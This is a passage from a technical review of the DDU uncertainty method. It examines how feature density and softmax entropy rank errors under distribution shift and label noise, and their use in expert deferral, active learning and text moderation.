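DDU did best on all three measures, and the paper describes its lead as consistent. Like the tests by Postels and colleagues, these measures assess the ranking of errors, so DDU's results show that a feature density can sometimes rank errors well. In one of the paper's example images, the network mislabels a large patch. The density is low over the whole patch, while the entropy is high only along its edges.

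The shift itself may explain some of the disagreement. In ordinary photographs, unusual patches may be a main cause of low density, and these are often hard to classify. Darkness or rain may change the features of almost every pixel in a scene, including the many that the network still labels correctly.

The two teams also fitted their Gaussians differently. Mukhoti and colleagues used the labels to fit one Gaussian to each class's pixels. Postels and colleagues describe a mixture of 20 Gaussians, as many as there are classes, but don't say whether they used the labels to assign pixels to them. If they didn't, a common class such as road could take up several Gaussians and leave none for a rare class, so correctly labelled pixels of the rare class would look novel.

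Their appendix describes a different procedure, though only for MIR. It reduces each pixel's 1,024 features to 32 and fits 10 Gaussians to 100,000 randomly chosen feature vectors. Ten Gaussians are too few to give each of the 20 classes its own. The reduction to 32 features also discards directions in which the training features vary little, and a corruption might show up in those directions. The appendix doesn't specify whether DDU's density used the same procedure, and it gives no training settings for DDU's segmentation network.

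The fitting method alone probably can't explain the CARLA result. The main text describes the same mixture for MIR and DDU, yet MIR's AUROC was 74.4% and DDU's was 46.7%. The networks' features may have differed, or the paper may omit some detail of how the team fitted or scored DDU's Gaussians. Running both versions of the fit on the same network would show how much the fitting method matters.

### Whether adding softmax entropy improves the ranking

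DDU's published rule uses softmax entropy as well as density, so a defender could reply that density is only half of the method. Postels and colleagues measured DDU's density and the entropy of an ordinary network separately, but did not test the rule that combines them. The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues also gave DDU a single score for each task.

The objection is fair, but Postels and colleagues also used only half of the ensemble's output, its mutual information, and it still ranked errors far better than density did. Mutual information may have had an advantage because, as Mucsányi and colleagues found, it is strongly correlated with the aleatoric score. It therefore probably responds to both ambiguity and novelty, and both cause errors. A density that ignored ambiguity would miss errors on familiar ambiguous images, so part of its disadvantage comes from working as designed.

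Using the entropy does not necessarily solve the problem, because the rule checks density first. In the earlier example with 100 digits, a strict density threshold flags the 50 dim digits as novel, even though the network classified them all correctly. The rule never uses their low entropy. A looser threshold lets them pass, and the entropy then correctly ranks them below the ambiguous digits. The rule's success under gradual shift therefore depends on how quickly density falls compared with accuracy.

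A density threshold taken from the training images would worsen the problem, since it could flag more than half of ordinary new CIFAR-10 images as novel even before any shift. Heavy blur or noise could push nearly all the rest below the threshold, leaving very few images to be assessed by softmax entropy.

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later tested combinations of the two kinds of score, but on medical texts. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, they fine-tuned pretrained language models and measured how well each score selected cases to decline. One of their methods, HUQ, resembles DDU's rule. For texts with high density, it uses only a softmax score, one minus the highest class probability. For texts with low density, it takes a weighted average of the text's density and softmax ranks. Using ranks avoids comparing log densities with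 probabilities. A revised version, HUQ-2, squares the ranks and gives each score less weight when the other indicates high uncertainty.

The table shows their results on three hospital tasks. A score of 0 means no better than declining cases at random, and a score of 1 means declining them in the best possible order.

| Task | Softmax score | DDU density | HUQ | HUQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
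| Diagnosing outpatients | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The combination of density and softmax clearly beat either score alone at predicting deaths and assigning codes, so density contained useful information that the softmax score lacked. For outpatient diagnoses, density alone was useless, and the combination did about as well as softmax alone. On five smaller data sets about depression and anxiety, the results were mixed, and the margins of error were often larger than the differences. MC dropout beat both combinations at predicting deaths, with 0.49.

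The paper also reports an entropy score, but its value for predicting deaths can't be right. With only two outcomes, entropy and the highest probability always rank cases in the same order, yet the paper gives −0.27 for entropy and 0.38 for the softmax score. The softmax score is therefore the safer comparison.

*Density-Softmax* (2023) presents another single-pass approach, which uses density to adjust the class probabilities. It reports uncertainty estimates under shift that are competitive with those of SNGP and ensembles, and sometimes better. Adjusting the probabilities may reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it gives up DDU's intended separation of novelty from ambiguity, because either can raise the entropy of the resulting probabilities.

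The medical results make a combined rule more promising, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not gradually corrupt the texts. They also used labelled validation data to choose the density threshold and the weights of the two scores, and those choices may not suit heavily shifted data. In clean images, most errors might come from ambiguity, so a good combination would rely mainly on the softmax score. As fog thickens, more errors come from the shift, and density might need more weight. Labelled images at several levels of fog could show how to adjust the weights, but users often won't have labels for the conditions in which the system starts to fail.

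## Densities fitted on wrongly labelled training data

DDU fits one Gaussian per class, using the training images that carry that class's label, so a clear 4 wrongly labelled as a 9 is used to fit the Gaussian for 9s. Wrong labels, known as label noise, enter a training set when annotators misclick or when a program copies labels from the web.

An ambiguous image can have conflicting labels without any of them being wrong, like those that Mukhoti and colleagues sampled for Dirty-MNIST. If an image could be a 4 or a 9, a network that gives each label a probability of one half has learned something about the image, whereas a network that gives a clear 4 a 20% chance of being a 9 has learned only how often the annotators made mistakes. Results on Dirty-MNIST therefore don't show how label noise affects DDU.

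### How swapped labels stretch the Gaussians

Suppose first that the network's features are the same as they would be with correct labels, and only the Gaussian fit uses the wrong labels. Let the 4s and 9s be two classes of equal size with the same covariance matrix S, and let Δ be the vector from the mean of the 4s to the mean of the 9s. If a fraction η of the labels in each class is swapped, the images labelled 4 are a mixture of real 4s (a fraction 1 − η) and real 9s (a fraction η), so their mean moves by ηΔ towards the 9s.

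The real 4s now lie ηΔ from the fitted mean, and the real 9s lie (1 − η)Δ from it. Mixing the two groups therefore adds this to the covariance matrix:

(1 − η) · η²ΔΔᵀ + η · (1 − η)²ΔΔᵀ = η(1 − η)ΔΔᵀ.

The Gaussian for the 9s changes in the same way, with its mean moving towards the 4s.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the 4s centre on (0, 0), the 9s centre on (4, 0), and every variance is 1. Swapping 20% of the labels moves each mean by 0.8, to (0.8, 0) and (3.2, 0). The variance along the first feature rises from 1 to 1 + 0.16 × 16, or 3.56, while the variance along the second feature stays at 1.

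| Features | Log density, correct labels | Log density, 20% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), true centre of the 4s | −2.53 | −3.02 |
| (2, 0), halfway between the classes | −3.84 | −2.68 |
| (−4, 0), beyond the 4s on the same line | −10.5 | −6.4 |
| (0, 6), far off the line | −20.5 | −21.0 |
| 1% threshold | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The midpoint now has a higher density than the true centre of either class. This reversal begins when about 8% of the labels are wrong. The point at (−4, 0), which the rule used to flag as novel, is now just within the threshold for familiar points. The point at (0, 6) is still clearly novel, because swapping labels stretches the Gaussians only along the line between the class means.

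The damage is greater when the classes are farther apart. With the 9s centred on (10, 0) and correct labels, the midpoint between the classes has a log density of −14.3, and the rule flags it. Swapping 20% of the labels raises this to −3.5, above the −3.9 at the class centres. The density is then highest at the midpoint, where there are almost no training images.

With ten classes, wrong labels can widen the Gaussians in at most nine independent directions, because the differences between ten class means span at most nine dimensions. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, so at least 631 directions keep their original spread. An image of a shoe that differs from digits in those directions should still be easy to detect, but an unfamiliar symbol that combines parts of several digits is more likely to be mistaken for a familiar one.

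### What the noise does to softmax entropy

Training on wrong labels raises the softmax entropy of clear inputs. If 20% of the labels in the two-class example are wrong and the network learns this rate, it gives a clear 4 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is then 0.50 nats, compared with 0.003 under correct labels. The ambiguous midpoint stays at 0.69 nats. Ambiguous inputs therefore still have higher entropy than clear ones, but most of the gap disappears.

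An entropy of 0.50 nats correctly describes the uncertainty about which label an equally careless annotator would record, but it greatly overstates the uncertainty about which digit the image shows.

Uneven label noise can also make entropy rank inputs wrongly by ambiguity. Suppose annotators confuse 4s with 9s 20% of the time but label every other digit correctly. A clear 4 then gets an entropy of 0.50 nats, while a 3 with a genuine 15% chance of being an 8 gets only 0.42, so the clear digit would rank as more ambiguous.

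A user who knows the noise rate η can easily correct the two-class probabilities by replacing an output of p with (p − η) / (1 − 2η). At η = 0.2, an output of 0.8 becomes 1 and an output of 0.5 stays at 0.5. But a user who guesses a rate of 0.25 would turn 0.8 into 1.1, which is not a probability.

### When the network memorizes the wrong labels

The calculation above fails if the network memorizes individual labelling errors. The final layer separates classes with flat boundaries in feature space, so the network must move an image's features across a boundary to reproduce its wrong label. A 9 mislabelled as a 4 then lies closer to the other images labelled 4, and the Gaussian for the 4s may stretch less than the formula predicts. However, the features of new images that resemble the mislabelled 9 may also shift toward the 4s, which would make the features less reliable.

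Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), from the group behind the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, provide evidence for this in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*. When they replaced 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels with random other classes, a ResNet-34's accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 94.8% to 62.0%. The correct label was still by far the most common one for each kind of image, so a network that had learned only the noise rate would have kept choosing it. The large drop therefore points to memorization of the wrong labels.

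Label noise does not always cause such a drop. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.87 to 0.95 on correctly labelled test data for networks trained on simulated genomic data with 15% or 30% of the labels of two classes swapped. With half the labels swapped, the networks could no longer tell the two classes apart. How far the formula applies therefore depends on the network, the data and the length of training. DDU's standard schedule for CIFAR-10 makes 350 passes through the training set, which gives a network plenty of opportunity to memorize the labels.

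### Gaussians that ignore outlying images

Lee and colleagues kept the trained network unchanged but fitted the Gaussians to its features differently. They used a robust method, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), to search for the most compact group of images within each class. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures a group's volume, so including mislabelled images far from the rest should increase the determinant.

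Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates the answer:

1. It picks a random subset of (N_c + D + 1)/2 images, where N_c is the number of images with the class's label and D is the number of features.
2. It computes the subset's mean and covariance matrix.
3. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of every image in the class and keeps the closest ones as the new subset.
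4. It repeats the last two steps. Lee and colleagues stopped after two rounds because more brought little improvement.

They then averaged the classes' covariance matrices into one shared matrix and used the Gaussians to classify images. The table gives accuracy in percent on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, with all Gaussians fitted to the last layer's features.

| Network | Wrong labels | Softmax | Ordinary Gaussians | MCD Gaussians |
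|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 20% | 80.88 | 82.97 | 83.86 |
| ResNet-34 | 40% | 61.98 | 65.92 | 68.03 |
| ResNet-34 | 60% | 39.96 | 42.76 | 44.87 |
| DenseNet-100 | 20% | 81.01 | 85.12 | 86.54 |
| DenseNet-100 | 40% | 72.34 | 76.75 | 80.27 |
| DenseNet-100 | 60% | 55.42 | 60.14 | 67.67 |

Even ordinary Gaussians beat the softmax layer in every row, and MCD added 0.9 to 7.5 points. Combining Gaussians from several layers helped further, raising the DenseNet's accuracy at 60% noise to 75.45%. Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers were more stable as the noise increased.

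None of this tests novelty detection, and good accuracy doesn't imply a good density. In the two-class example, the fitted means stay equally far from (2, 0) after the swap, so the Gaussians classify every point as before. But the density is now highest at (2, 0), and (−4, 0) is now mistaken for a familiar point.

The paper's formula for the ordinary fit contains the same η(1 − η) term as the derivation above. The paper also proves that MCD recovers the correct mean and covariance matrix under certain conditions, including that mislabelled images scatter more widely than correctly labelled ones. A plain label swap violates this condition, because the real 9s among the 4s are as tightly grouped as the 4s. MCD should still work in the two-class example, because the most compact subset available contains only real 4s.

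Realistic labelling errors are harder to remove than random ones. Lee and colleagues trained weak classifiers on 5% of CIFAR-10 and used their predictions as labels for the rest. About a third of the labels were wrong, with errors such as cats labelled as dogs. Their method, which combines several layers, improved on softmax by only 1.1 to 1.9 points, compared with 9.5 points for a DenseNet with 40% random errors. This is probably because the network also gives the mislabelled cats features similar to those of dogs, so those features aren't outliers.

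### Novelty detection after training on noisy labels

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested novelty detection directly by training 396 classifiers on correct and incorrect labels and applying 20 detectors to each. Some of the wrong labels came from people, as in CIFAR-10N, where three online workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. The majority vote is wrong for 9% of images, a randomly chosen worker's label for 17%, and the worst of the three labels for 40%. Ambiguous photographs are easier to mislabel, so some of these wrong labels may be defensible.

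Three of the detectors use Gaussians: the plain Mahalanobis distance, a relative version that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, and a multi-layer version that combines distances from several layers. The table compares them with the distance to the nearest training images, which uses no labels once the network is trained, and with the highest softmax probability. Each value is the median AUROC over seven sets of novel images.

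| Training labels | Wrong labels | Mahalanobis | Relative | Multi-layer | Nearest neighbours | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 96.07 | 92.92 | 92.57 | 93.63 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 87.93 | 89.38 | 83.89 | 90.07 | 85.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 92.37 | 89.07 | 81.80 | 87.74 | 85.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 86.74 | 84.03 | 82.95 | 86.30 | 82.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 80.10 | 83.28 | 84.85 | 83.29 | 79.85 |
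| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 74.96 | 76.00 | 77.47 | 75.67 | 70.92 |
| Clothing1M | 0% | 87.12 | 75.81 | 95.36 | 85.32 | 77.57 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 90.98 | 71.43 | 95.44 | 85.50 | 66.02 |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance lost 9.3 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 40%. The nearest-neighbour score, which wrong labels can affect only through the features, lost 7.3 points. This suggests that worse features also caused most of the Mahalanobis distance's loss, and that distorted Gaussians caused a smaller part.

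That estimate is rough, because each entry is the best result among 18 networks with different designs, starting points and stopping times. This selection favours lucky results and probably explains why the Mahalanobis distance did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%. It could also explain the apparent improvement on Clothing1M.

Feature distances had another advantage over softmax. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how well each detector separated novel images from familiar images that the network had misclassified. The softmax score had a median AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. Only four detectors reached 60%, among them the plain and multi-layer Mahalanobis distances. This matters more under label noise, because the network then misclassifies more familiar images. The comparison gives some support to checking density before entropy, as DDU does, although 60% is still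 poor.

Pretraining did not remove the problem. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was trained on half of the classes in a dataset of bird or aircraft images, and the other classes served as novel images. Adding wrong labels to the training data again pushed novelty detection towards chance.

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) found a different pattern for the Mahalanobis distance. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels and averaged the AUROC over six novel data sets.

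| Wrong labels | Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.91 | 90.07 |
| 10% | 77.72 | 85.64 |
| 30% | 77.78 | 82.97 |
| 50% | 80.74 | 74.40 |

Raising the share of wrong labels above 10% did not make the Mahalanobis distance worse, while softmax continued to get worse. This fits the derivation, in which wrong labels don't affect most directions in feature space. But the distance also missed many novel images to begin with, so it had less room to get worse. With 10% or 30% wrong labels, it did worse than chance on photographs of places.

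De Jong and colleagues, among others, have added label noise to test other uncertainty scores. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaced 10% to 50% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights.

None of these studies tests the full DDU method with label noise. Their Gaussian detectors share one covariance matrix across all classes, whereas DDU fits one per class. If annotators confuse only cats and dogs, the wrong labels would distort DDU's fit mainly for those two classes, while a shared matrix would spread a weaker distortion over every class. The studies also don't use spectral normalization, and we don't know whether it would make the network less likely to memorize wrong labels.

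CIFAR-10N would make a direct test easy. One could train DDU on the noisy labels, fit the Gaussians once with those labels and once with the correct ones, and compare the AUROCs. Any difference would come from the fit, since the network would be the same. Comparing the AUROC from the correct-label fit with that of DDU both trained and fitted on correct labels would show how much the noisy labels lowered the AUROC by damaging the features.

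### What the remedies cost

Robust covariance estimates are the easiest remedy to try, because they leave the network unchanged. For a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) would keep about 2,820 of the 5,000 images in each class. Fewer images make the fit less accurate. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of new images would rise from about 734 with all 5,000 images to roughly 828, even if MCD chose its subset at random.

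MCD also keeps only the central images of each class, so the Gaussians are too narrow. In the two-class example with 20% wrong labels, the fitted variances would be about 0.41 instead of 1. Setting the density threshold on held-out images would largely correct for both effects. But the classes in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are so small that every subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so MCD cannot choose among the subsets without further changes. A robust fit also does not correct memorized features or the softmax entropy.

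A user might instead fit the Gaussians on a small set of carefully checked images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this and found that fitting on the full noisy training set worked better for both the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances. Their checked set for CIFAR-10 had only 1,000 images, about 100 per class. A set this small would be an even worse choice for DDU, which needs more images per class than it has features.

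Removing suspect labels before training can also protect the features, but it requires a way to identify them. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks that select low-loss images for each other, on the assumption that an image with a high loss is probably mislabelled. Lee and colleagues found that it raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise from 48.9% to 74.1%. Al Azad and Ibrahim found that a nearest-neighbour score on co-teaching's features had an AUROC of only 56.4% at the same noise rate. The two studies used different networks, but their results suggest that a remedy shouldn't be chosen by accuracy alone.

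DivideMix also selects low-loss images, but it keeps the others as unlabelled training data. At 50% noise, its AUROC was 92.6%. Keeping the suspect images may have helped, although at 10% noise DivideMix did worse than several methods with no mechanism for handling wrong labels.

Removing high-loss images has another drawback for DDU, because ambiguous images also have a high loss. A digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9 has a loss of 0.69 even when the network's probabilities are exactly right. If a filter removes such digits, DDU may classify new ones as novel instead of ambiguous, as it can with any carefully curated training set.

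Fitting the density without class labels keeps wrong labels out of the fit. The simplest version fits a single Gaussian to all the training features. In the two-class example, its mean is (2, 0) and its variance along the first feature is 5. Swapping half of all the labels would give each class's Gaussian this same mean and variance. A single Gaussian therefore has the same fault as class Gaussians fitted under the worst possible label noise, even when every label is correct.

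A nearest-neighbour score avoids this fault because it doesn't fill the gaps between classes. For CIFAR-10 and a Wide-ResNet-28-10, it requires storing 32 million feature values, about eight times as many as DDU's ten covariance matrices contain. A direct search also compares each new image with all 50,000 training images. The CIFAR-10N results show that the score still gets worse when training on noisy labels damages the features.

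Changing the training addresses both the features and the entropy. One approach estimates how often each class receives each wrong label and builds those rates into the loss, so the network learns to predict the true class. With this correction, Al Azad and Ibrahim measured a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 93.4% at 50% noise. Their own method, NOODLE, adds a penalty that encourages the features to lie close to a few directions. On a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, it scored 89.4%, compared with 65.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Both approaches require retraining, and estimating the error rates is harder with more classes.

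Stopping training early is less work. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that it improved novelty detection for almost all detectors, probably because networks tend to memorize wrong labels late in training. They chose the stopping point using correctly labelled validation images, so a user would still need to check some labels by hand. A thousand checked images may be enough to decide when to stop, though too few to fit DDU's Gaussians.

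## Using the two scores to decide when to answer, query or defer

Each of DDU's two scores can be high or low, and each of the four combinations calls for a different response. The table uses a digit classifier as an example.

| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | a clear 4 | answer |
| high | high | a familiar kind of stroke between a 4 and a 9 | get more information about this digit, or defer |
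| low | low | an unfamiliar symbol that the network confidently calls a 7 | ask an expert, and consider training on the label |
| low | high | an unfamiliar symbol with probabilities spread over several digits | ask an expert, and ignore the entropy for now |

The rest of the postcode might settle the ambiguous stroke, but more training data won't. Deferring to a person helps only if that person has information the network doesn't, because someone who sees only the same picture also has to guess.

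An expert's label for an unfamiliar symbol settles that case, and the network can also learn from it. Learning from the label helps only if the symbol is relevant to the task, since labelling shoes won't make a digit classifier better at reading digits.

When density is low and entropy is high, the entropy may come from ambiguity or from too little training on similar symbols. Labelling such symbols and retraining the network should raise their density. Entropy that stays high after retraining is better evidence of ambiguity.

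### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of an expert

The table doesn't say how low a density or how high an entropy should trigger a response. That depends on what mistakes and experts cost. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and E the cost of sending an input to an expert, including the expert's own mistakes. For a familiar input whose most likely class has probability p, the system should answer if

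(1 − p) · W < E.

With a W of 50 and an E of 5, it should answer when p is above 0.9, assuming the probabilities are well calibrated.

Entropy is useful for recognizing ambiguity, but it can't replace the highest probability, p, in this rule because p determines the expected loss from answering. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to the digit 4 and 0.3 to 9, the entropy is 0.61 nats. If it instead spreads the 0.3 evenly over all nine other digits, the entropy rises to 1.27 nats, but the chance of a wrong answer is still 30%.

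For an input that might be novel, let r be the probability that it is novel, given its density. If the network's answers to novel inputs are always wrong, the chance of an error is

r + (1 − r)(1 − p).

If p is 0.99 and the costs are the same as before, asking the expert is cheaper once r exceeds about 9%. To convert a log density of −1,300 into a value of r, a user needs labelled examples from the conditions in which the system will run and an estimate of how common novel inputs are there.

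The rule must also account for the future expert reviews a label could save. If 30 labels would teach the network a new way of writing a 7, and 300 more such 7s will arrive later, the labels could save up to 300 reviews, or ten per label. Let V be the expected saving from one label. The net cost of asking is then E − V, so asking can make sense even if answering would cost less for a one-off input. V is close to zero for an ambiguous stroke of a familiar kind.

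A third option is to get more information about the input. Suppose a check costs 1 and settles an ambiguous digit 90% of the time, and an expert who can settle the rest costs 5. Checking first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 5 for going straight to the expert. If the check settles only 10% of the digits, the expected cost rises to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the system should skip the check.

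Deferring to an expert who sees only the same picture can be worse than answering. If the digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, answering has an expected loss of 25. If having the expert look at the digit adds a loss of 5 and the expert is also wrong half the time, deferring has an expected loss of 5 + 25, or 30.

### Why most flagged inputs can be familiar

Even a low rate of false alarms can fill an expert's queue with familiar inputs. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are novel. The density threshold catches 60% of the novel inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones. The system then sends the expert 60 novel and 99 familiar inputs, so only 38% of the queue is novel. It answers the other 40 novel inputs as if they were familiar.

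The threshold can still be worthwhile. With the costs from before, the expert's work costs 795 and the 40 missed inputs cost 2,000, a total of 2,795, compared with 5,000 for answering all 100 novel inputs wrongly. This assumes that the network classifies every familiar input correctly, so the 99 false alarms bring no benefit.

Suppose fog lowers the feature density of familiar inputs without causing the network to misclassify them. In the table, the false-alarm rate rises while the threshold and the number of detected novel inputs stay the same.

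| Familiar inputs flagged | Inputs sent to the expert | Share that are novel | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 159 | 38% | 2,795 |
| 5% | 555 | 11% | 4,775 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 3% | 12,200 |
| 50% | 5,010 | 1% | 27,050 |

If the false-alarm rate is above about 5.5%, the system would do better to ignore density and answer everything. The published 1% threshold, which comes from the training images, could produce a false-alarm rate above 5.5% even without fog.

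Fog usually causes some mistakes too, so some alarms on foggy images are useful. With these costs, asking the expert is worthwhile when the network would get more than 10% of such images wrong. The user therefore needs to know the network's accuracy on foggy images as well as their feature density, especially since density ranked errors poorly in several tests under distribution shift.

Capping the number of queries limits the expert's workload but not the number of novel inputs missed. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the threshold flags 2,040 inputs, of which 60 are novel. If the expert has time for only 159 of the flagged inputs and the novel ones are spread evenly through the queue, the expert will see about five novel inputs.

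The expert's labels also give a biased estimate of how well the system works, because the expert never sees the inputs the system failed to flag. Checking a random sample of the answered inputs would correct this, but the sample has to be large. In the first example, 40 of the 9,841 answered inputs are novel, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one novel input on average.

### Getting more information about an ambiguous input

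Hoarau and colleagues built a procedure for gathering information in stages, starting with the cheapest kind. One of their tasks is to identify an insect from a photograph, the location where it was found, and its DNA. The procedure needed all three before accepting an answer for one beetle, but only the photograph and location for another.

The procedure uses conformal prediction to decide when to stop. This method uses held-out labelled examples to choose a set of possible labels for each input, so that the sets contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If the set has only one label, the procedure answers. If it has several, the procedure compares the two kinds of uncertainty and then either labels more training examples or obtains the next kind of information. If several labels remain and there is no more information to obtain, it gives no answer.

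With better information, the system could accept more answers. With DNA and 1,000 training examples, it accepted answers for 2,353 of 4,000 test insects, and 97.8% of those answers were right. With photographs and locations, it accepted only 327, even after training on 20,000 examples, and 89.9% of those were right.

The 89.9% figure for the insects can fall below the 95% target without breaking the guarantee, because the guarantee covers the average over all inputs, not the subset for which only one label remains. A user who plans to act on the accepted answers should measure accuracy on those answers directly. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples, and dataset shift can violate that assumption.

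The value of collecting more information also depends on which labels are in doubt. In the hospital data, the classifier found 0% of *E. coli* infections from basic patient records, 2% after adding laboratory tests and 40% after adding microbiological cultures. For hypertension, it found 21%, 30% and 27% of cases. A culture may therefore be worth its cost for a suspected infection but not for hypertension.

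Hoarau and colleagues took their uncertainty scores from ensembles, Bayesian networks and distances between inputs, not from a Gaussian feature density.

### Labelling novel inputs in active learning

Mukhoti and colleagues used active learning to test whether low density identifies inputs worth labelling. They started with 20 randomly chosen MNIST digits, trained a ResNet-18, labelled the five images with the lowest density, and retrained on the enlarged set. They repeated this until they had 300 labels. In comparison runs, they chose images by softmax entropy or by the uncertainty of an ensemble of three networks.

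| Method of choosing images | Labels needed for 90% accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| DDU density | 160 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |

With DDU's density score, the model needed 140 new labels beyond the 20 starting ones, 38% fewer than the 225 it needed with softmax entropy. DDU was about as efficient as the ensemble's mutual information and required a third as much training after each round. On CIFAR-10, where the labelled set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images in steps of 500, DDU also beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

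A harder experiment used a pool of 1,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The aim was still to classify ordinary digits. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50%. DDU did much better than SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16, and it beat the ensemble's predictive entropy. Only the ensemble's mutual information did comparably well.

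This result would be expected if selecting by entropy wastes labels on ambiguous digits and selecting by density doesn't. But the starting set contained only clear digits, so ambiguous digits should also have been unfamiliar, and it isn't obvious why selecting by density didn't pick them.

DDU probably selected many ambiguous images from the mixed pool. It reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels when the pool held ordinary digits, but only 70% with 240 labels when the pool was mixed. If it had consistently picked the ordinary digits from the mixed pool, it should have done about as well in both cases. Ambiguous images made up 98% of the mixed pool, so 220 images chosen at random would have included only three or four ordinary digits.

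The two methods may differ mainly in which images they select after labelling the first ambiguous ones. Once the training set includes a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, similar digits have a higher density, so the density method selects other kinds of images. Softmax entropy can stay high for all of these digits, because training on conflicting labels teaches the network to split its probability between 4 and 9. The entropy method can therefore keep requesting labels for the same kind of digit.

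The ten separately labelled copies of each ambiguous image would make this worse. After one copy joins the training set, the other nine should have high feature density, so they would not count as novel, but they can all still have high softmax entropy.

Another possibility is that the blended digits were not especially novel. An autoencoder tends to produce smooth, average-looking shapes, so an ordinary digit in unusual handwriting might lie farther from the training features than a blend does. The covariance matrices were singular throughout the experiment, which complicates any explanation.

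Counting the ordinary and ambiguous digits in each batch would help decide between these explanations. If selection by density picked ambiguous digits early and then stopped, training on them had made them score as familiar. If it rarely picked them, the blends were closer to ordinary digits than expected from their missing labels. Starting with a few ambiguous digits in the training set would be a fairer test of whether density is unaffected by ambiguity itself.

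The pool also contained only digits. In a pool collected from the web, the images with the lowest density might be shoes, screenshots and damaged files. Selecting by density would then waste labels on irrelevant images, much as selecting by entropy wastes them on ambiguous ones. The expert's labels must be correct, because wrong ones distort the Gaussians used to choose the next images.

### Later results for choosing labels

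Density looks less useful for choosing which inputs to label in the *probly* benchmark. On CIFAR-10, it beat random choice but did slightly worse than softmax entropy. On a set of letters described by numerical measurements, its average accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for random choice. Margin sampling, which picks inputs whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities, reached 95.9% with an ordinary network. Such inputs are ambiguous in DDU's terms.

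With other methods in the benchmark too, choosing inputs by total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty alone. The difference was largest on a synthetic dataset with five classes, where a deep ensemble averaged 85.7% with total uncertainty and 78.3% with epistemic uncertainty. MC dropout averaged 82.2% and 65.5%, respectively. Random choice reached 87.5% on the same data, so choosing by either kind of uncertainty could be worse than choosing at random.

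*probly* suggests that this happens because aleatoric scores are high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help to place the boundary. A network may assign a digit probability 0.5 of being a 4 and 0.5 of being a 9 because the digit is ambiguous, or because the network hasn't learned where 4s end and 9s begin. In the second case, a label is worth getting even though the input looks ambiguous.

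Skipping familiar, ambiguous inputs when choosing what to label works best once the network has learned the class boundaries, because early in training softmax entropy also reflects what the network has yet to learn. The mixed MNIST pool is an extreme case of the opposite situation, where high entropy mostly reflects ambiguity because nearly all the images were ambiguous by design. A user could compare the two scores on a small pilot batch and check how often several annotators disagree about the images that entropy selects.

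A related problem is knowing when to stop collecting labels. In a case study of a random forest learning continuously from a data stream, *probly* showed that epistemic uncertainty rose after an abrupt change, then fell as the model saw more of the new data. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the new region had noisy labels. Once epistemic uncertainty had fallen, more labels of the same kind would have helped little. DDU would have to retrain its network, or at least refit its Gaussians, before its density score could show a similar fall in epistemic uncertainty.

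### Sending uncertain texts to human moderators

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) used DDU's density in HUQ, a method for deciding which texts a person should review. Most of the paper's tasks involved detecting toxic language, where people often disagree about the correct label. A later study tested HUQ on medical texts.

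As in that study, a familiar text gets only a softmax rank, while an unfamiliar one gets a weighted average of its density and softmax ranks. HUQ also splits familiar texts into clear and ambiguous ones. It ranks clear texts only against other familiar texts but ranks ambiguous texts against all texts, which can move them up the order.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts, and an unfamiliar one ranks 900th in uncertainty by density and 300th by softmax. With weights of 0.8 for density and 0.2 for softmax, its combined score is 780. A familiar, clear text can't score above 600 if only 600 of the texts are familiar.

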